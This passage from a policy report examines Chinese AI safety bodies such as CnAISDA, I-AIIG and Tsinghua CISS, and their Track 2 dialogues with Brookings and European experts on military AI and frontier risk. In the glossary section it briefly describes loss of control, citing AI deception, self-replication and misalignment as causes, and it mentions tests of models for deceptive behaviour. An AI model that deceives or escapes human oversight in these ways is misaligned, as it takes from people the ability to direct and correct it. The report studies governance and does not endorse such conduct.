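The count includes nearly four years of releases that predate the commitments, and companies may have run tests privately. The transparency pledge also covers disclosure of companies' safety practices and their models' functions, limits and risks, but it does not mention test scores, so a company can follow its wording without publishing results.

### I-AIIG and Xue Lan

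I-AIIG has no laboratory or industry alliance. Its influence comes largely from its dean, Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, from outside government. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it published ethical norms in 2021, including one calling for AI to remain under human control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also credits Xue as lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that describes AI safety as a global public good.

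Xue is equally well known abroad, and few others in Chinese AI policy can speak to Chinese and foreign audiences with comparable authority. In 2024 Xue and many Western scientists co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. Xue has also signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, took part in the CPIFA dialogue, and heads Tsinghua's Schwarzman Scholars programme, where about 80% of the students come from outside China.

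The institute's public events are much closer to Beijing's diplomatic priorities than Xue's *Science* article. I-AIIG runs an International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance and has held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for four years in a row. More than 300 people attended the latest Shanghai forum, on 18 July 2026, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). A United Nations University hub helped organise it, and the Chinese or regional offices of the UN's development, children's and cultural agencies supported it. Alexander De Croo, who heads the UN Development Programme, gave the keynote.

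Xue told the forum that the debate had moved from whether to govern AI to how to do it in practice. Xue also presented a draft index of "AI capacity" in 92 countries, which measures how well a country turns computing power, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. The index includes scores for both governance and development, and according to it, regulation is falling behind in many countries. A Tsinghua colleague, Zhu Xufeng, launched a framework for assessing the risks of AI agents. Most of the programme, however, dealt with standards, training and help for developing countries.

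I-AIIG also co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This work gives it good access to UN agencies and supports China's argument that the UN should lead AI governance. Its discussions of extreme risks tend to be smaller and more private. In July 2025, for example, it co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with Concordia AI, CISS, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. The workshop's rules forbade participants to reveal who said what.

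### How CnAISDA came about

CAICT and Tsinghua are both members of CnAISDA. The idea for CnAISDA came from the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Chinese scientists who already worried about catastrophic risks wanted a body that could talk to those institutes.

In June 2024 several Chinese experts publicly welcomed the idea of an AI safety institute at a Beijing conference. A month later the Party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without saying whether that meant an institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up organisations and websites, each apparently hoping to become the official institute. The contest ended in February 2025, when I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted CnAISDA's launch alongside the Paris AI summit.

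Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two research bodies under MIIT: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Neither CIIS nor CICIR is on the list. However, the network's most prominent spokesperson, Fu Ying, is a diplomat and former vice foreign minister who leads CISS.

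A network spared the government from choosing among the rivals. Canada, France and India had also distributed the task among existing institutions. Singer and colleagues add that this design leaves Beijing free to decide later who, if anyone, should test frontier models on the state's behalf. The Chinese name includes the word "network" and puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

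CnAISDA can represent China at meetings with foreign institutes, bring Chinese experts together and issue joint texts. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also gives safety institutes an active role beside the UN, a more flexible position than the foreign ministry usually takes. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, became the first official to confirm publicly that CnAISDA had government support. A year later CnAISDA held a closed-door session in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with CISS among the co-hosts, as I-AIIG reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

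CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do, and it cannot compel a company to do anything. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget that outsiders could identify, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and grown to more than 100 people. The US government has made contact harder by putting the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the network mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and less out of concern about catastrophic risk. A foreign institute can use CnAISDA to find the right people, but will need to work with a member institution on anything technical.

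### Were CAICT and I-AIIG the right counterparts?

Before CnAISDA existed, foreign safety institutes had to guess which Chinese organisations to contact. In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, searched public sources for government-linked Chinese organisations doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended CAICT for evaluations, the committee TC260 for standards, and I-AIIG and the Beijing Academy of AI for international cooperation. It recommended Shanghai AI Lab for both technical work and cooperation.

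Four of these five later entered CnAISDA, I-AIIG through Tsinghua, which is a good result for a study based on open sources. I-AIIG's role in the Paris launch supports the advice most directly. (IAPS noted the overlap itself in 2025, and two of the study's authors also wrote the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, so the two works are not independent of each other.)

CAICT has kept testing models while other Chinese benchmarks fell behind, and it has closer ties to industry than any other member of the network. For a foreign institute, it is a better partner than Shanghai AI Lab on cyber misuse and on how a safety practice could become a Chinese industry standard. But an institute that wants to compare findings on biological weapons or deceptive models would do better to start with Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 the lab published tests of 18 models for such dangers, using software from the British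 institute.

### One list of names

In 2024 fifteen Chinese institutions, including the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, CICIR and CAICT, issued the *Research Report on Global AI Governance* through the World Internet Conference, the annual forum that the CAC organises. CIIS was again not among them. The report covers ten issues, from national sovereignty to intellectual property, and excludes military AI.

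CIIS's absence from the list does not mean that it is unimportant in this field. Tsinghua is missing too, and nobody would infer that Xue Lan has no influence on Chinese AI policy. Organisers may invite people they know, institutions may decline, and a think tank can contribute to a text without signing it. The CAC's forum also suits technical and security bodies better than the foreign ministry's researchers. The list shows only that CICIR and CAICT joined one public project. Evidence of what CIIS was doing at the time would have to come from its own publications or from people who have met its researchers.

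## Tsinghua CISS and the unofficial dialogues with American and European experts

CISS's AI talks are much better documented publicly than those of CIIS. CISS has run a dialogue with the Brookings Institution since 2019 and another with European experts since 2024. Da Wei directs the centre. Xiao Qian, its deputy director, is the most visible figure in its AI work and also a vice dean of I-AIIG.

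CISS belongs to a university, but it does commissioned research for ministries including foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026). The foreign ministry can therefore get advice on AI from Tsinghua as well as from its own think tank.

### The dialogue with Brookings

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Brookings approached Fu Ying, who then chaired CISS, and the two institutions held their first round that October. Fu's American co-founder was John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings. By June 2026 there had been 14 rounds, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

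The teams meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest founded. Colin Kahl, an undersecretary of defense under President Biden, heads the American team. The Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend each round.

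The dialogue is Track 2, but it has links to governments. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, but it does not name the observers or the departments.

Participants described their methods at a Brookings webinar in January 2025, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. They published nothing during the dialogue's first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos about how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considers these memos among its most useful products, because a military that thinks its rival is ignoring safety has a reason to be less careful too.

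The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States was responsible for an accident. Later, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed which dangers it worried about most.

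By April 2024 the teams had agreed that the laws of war apply to AI-enabled weapons, that people must oversee such weapons, and that only humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They still disagreed about how to distinguish an autonomous weapon from an intelligent one.

The Chinese participants were also more sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities, would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of CISS attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition that treats learning as an endless accumulation of experience, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical applications. The philosophical explanation has since become less convincing, as by September 2026 Xiao was citing the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai as Chinese executives who discuss AGI in public.

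### Two glossaries

The two teams found that they were using the same words for different things, so they wrote parallel glossaries and published the first editions in August 2024. Xiao and Zhu had reported "consensus on 25 terms" that April, but the published definitions differ, so the two sides seem to have agreed mainly on which terms needed defining. The American glossary (Brookings 2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more, "loss of control", in January 2026.

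In the American definition, loss of control means that humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The Chinese definition, by the military lawyer Li Qiang in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is broader. It includes any system that does not follow the objectives people intended, even if they can still intervene.

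If a targeting program mistakes a fishing boat for a warship while its operator can still switch it off, that is a loss of control under the Chinese definition but probably a malfunction under the American one. Li's entry also covers terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse. Li took that passage from the Chinese risk framework that TC260 and CNCERT published in 2025, so the unofficial glossary uses language close to that of Chinese regulators.

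The difference matters for the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. If they promise to report any "loss of control" without defining the term, China could expect warnings about malfunctions that American officials would not think to report.

"Meaningful human control" could cause similar trouble. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official military term in China, and interprets it as human confirmation at critical points, such as before a strike. The American definition also requires a properly tested weapon and trained operators who know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. An officer who approves a strike in two seconds because the computer recommends it might meet the Chinese standard but would fail the American one. Bessent's report that Trump and Xi want humans involved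 in military decisions does not settle what that involvement requires.

### From weapons to loss of control

The dialogue began with autonomous weapons, but its recent rounds have focused at least as much on frontier AI. At the 12th round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions the following month included a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population or immediately make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

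More than 30 people attended the 13th round, in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025), they discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and used specific cases to consider how to manage them. One exercise covered threats from non-state actors and another covered AI systems that behave inconsistently. The teams also discussed how to build on the Biden-Xi nuclear statement.

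The 14th round took place in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with more than 40 participants. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026), they returned to risk tiers and loss of control, and discussed biological security and ways of aligning AI systems with human intentions. CISS's notices on these two rounds list topics but give no tiers, thresholds or disagreements, so it is hard to tell how far the discussions got.

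### The European series and a session with Carnegie

CISS's partner for the European talks is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts. The two held four rounds in 2024 and 2025, mostly about military AI, and published a joint summary in April 2026.

In one scenario, set at sea, a system advising commanders misidentified civilian vessels. Participants worried about poor training data and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact each other after such a mistake. The other scenario involved AI-enabled weapons in a land war. Participants discussed who should be held responsible for unintended harm, and how to distinguish a fault in the weapon's design from a bad decision about how to use it.

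The experts recommended that confidence-building measures begin with technical problems such as bias and unreliability. Governments could then exchange information about vulnerabilities and serious incidents quickly enough to act on it. The summary also recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to give people time to think. These ideas are sensible but far from a usable agreement, which would need a list of reportable incidents and a deadline for reporting them.

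Tsinghua CISS and HD acknowledge that Chinese and European experts had different priorities, but don't explain who disagreed with whom. They list several open problems: how much countries should disclose about their systems, how to preserve human judgement in an emergency, and how governments can control a technology that private companies develop.

HD and CISS held a fifth round on 10 February 2026, the day before the American round in the same city. It covered misuse by non-state actors, the different risks of open and closed models, and ways of reporting incidents, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round* (2026). The schedule lets CISS discuss the same questions with Europeans and Americans in the same week. CISS drew on both conversations for a Chinese-language report on misuse, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026).

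CISS also held an online session with the Carnegie Endowment on 3 April 2025. The speakers discussed how Americans assess DeepSeek and how AI spreads in developing countries. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025), participants agreed that China and the United States should coordinate more on safety standards and share their experience with regulation.

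### Xiao Qian's advice to the two governments

Xiao (2026) published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, which proposes an agenda for the official talks, three weeks before Xi's state visit to the United States. She would begin with misuse of AI by non-state actors, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The governments could agree on which infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. For malfunctions of frontier AI, she proposes a joint technical working group on testing and incident reports. She also suggests talks on children's safety and jobs, where the politics may be easier.

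Her most practical proposal is for the relevant agencies to designate emergency contact points, which could later grow into a crisis channel. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Most of her complaints are about Washington, but she also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda of its own.

Her decision to start with misuse looks sound. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also judges that Chinese authorities are more likely to accept proposals about terrorists and criminals than proposals about loss of control, because regulators there still concentrate on information security and content. If so, loss of control, the topic that most interests the experts in the Brookings dialogue, may be one of the hardest to pass on to officials.

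### The wider field

CISS is one of many hosts of these dialogues. Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, two of them on frontier AI. That count is now out of date. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that Track 2 dialogues have become more numerous, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition of its survey of the field in July 2026.

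The Chinese hosts are varied. CPIFA, which is close to the foreign ministry, has its own AI dialogue. The China-U.S. Green Fund co-hosts a dialogue on the digital economy. Its October 2025 meeting in Beijing covered AI and semiconductors and ended with joint recommendations, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The Grandview Institute has co-organised talks on nuclear stability that covered AI, with support from the foundation CUSEF. AI was also on the agenda when Chinese government representatives met Asia Society and other Americans in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

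The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, whereas most of the other meetings rely on policy experts. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where 24 technical and governance experts signed a statement on "red lines" for AI, according to *AI Safety in China #13*. Signatories of the dialogues' statements include Turing Award winners from China and the West. These scientists can speak with authority about what a model might do but, like CISS, they cannot commit a government.

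### Evidence of influence

The dialogue's participants point above all to Biden and Xi's statement in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Kahl told the Brookings webinar that the teams had agreed on this principle during their talks and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and attributed the progress to the shared glossary.

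The talks could have influenced the agreement in Lima, since Brookings had publicly described the teams' common position seven months earlier. However, the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear use, so American officials did not need a Track 2 dialogue to suggest it. Any influence was more likely in Beijing, where the talks could have helped officials judge what Washington meant and whether it was safe to agree.

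Chinese participants have been more careful about taking credit. In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS calls the Lima statement an important foundation but does not attribute it to the dialogue. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants experts to go through those systems step by step to find acceptable limits. He also suggests that Britain, France and Russia adopt the Lima principle.

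A former senior American official made a similar claim about the November 2023 summit, where Biden and Xi agreed to start official AI talks. The official said in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that AI would probably not have been on the leaders' list without Track 2 talks. The official belonged to a group that met Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024. The article does not name the organisers, so this may have been a different series from the Brookings one. It reports that the American team met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards, which gave the team a route to the government.

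All of this testimony comes from people who took part in the talks or paid for them. They are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in showing that the talks worked. Independent evidence would be a government memo that cites the experts' work, or an account from an official who used that work when helping to draft the Lima statement.

The evidence that CISS influenced the 2026 official dialogue is an overlap in subject matter. The Dubai round covered risk tiers and the meaning of loss of control, which were also the first topics on the agenda that Yuyuan Tantian published before the planned November talks. Xiao proposed emergency contacts on 3 September, and the governments agreed on an incident channel later that month. But CAICT had its own system for ranking AI risks, and hotlines are a standard idea in arms control, so officials could easily have arrived at the same agenda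 without reading anything from CISS.

CISS's known contacts may also have been less useful in 2026, because the ministries it names as clients do not include the CAC, MIIT or the NDRC, to which the negotiator He Lifeng has ties. The list is incomplete, so CISS may well have readers at those agencies too.

### Technical experts, secrets and power

A common criticism is that these meetings include too few people who understand the technology. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more scientists and technical experts in Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues. In Xu and Sun (2024), *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Sun similarly called for scientists and companies to take part in the official talks.

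CISS can reply that its team is interdisciplinary, and the early work on the laws of war needed lawyers and strategists. That answer has weakened as the agenda has moved towards alignment and loss of control. The Chinese experts who spoke at the 2025 webinar work mainly on international relations, security and cyber governance. One practical obstacle, according to Xiao, is that researchers fear attending could make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Meetings in third countries only partly help with this.

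Critics also worry about leaks. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers the scientists' proposals unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or reveal what Western countries can do.

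As in the dispute over CICIR, these replies are stronger for policy than for the details of model testing. CISS meets with state security and military researchers. In July 2026 it held a seminar on military AI with people from CICIR and the Academy of Military Sciences, and one topic was how Track 2 could support official talks (*CISS Hosts Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, 2026). CISS did not name CIIS among the institutions, but its list was incomplete. Americans should assume that anything useful they tell CISS could reach the Chinese military.

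Sheehan raises the most serious objection, that the Chinese experts best placed to meet Americans often have little power at home. Xiao accepts much of it. She writes of an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, a phrase the Asia Society analysts also use, and wants more regular channels between experts and policymakers.

David Edelman, who worked in the American government and now takes part in the dialogue, thinks its lack of authority can be useful. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he argues that governments can examine an idea from Track 2 and deny any connection with it if it fails. Officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. His colleague Ryan Hass called the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Experts could help both sides prepare for such talks.

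Edelman's argument holds only if someone in government is listening, and this is a problem on the American side too. Kahl had served under Biden, so his access to the White House probably shrank when Trump returned. Official observers would partly solve this, because they can report to their governments whichever party is in power. CISS and HD recommend inviting observers from defence and foreign ministries to future rounds of the European dialogue.
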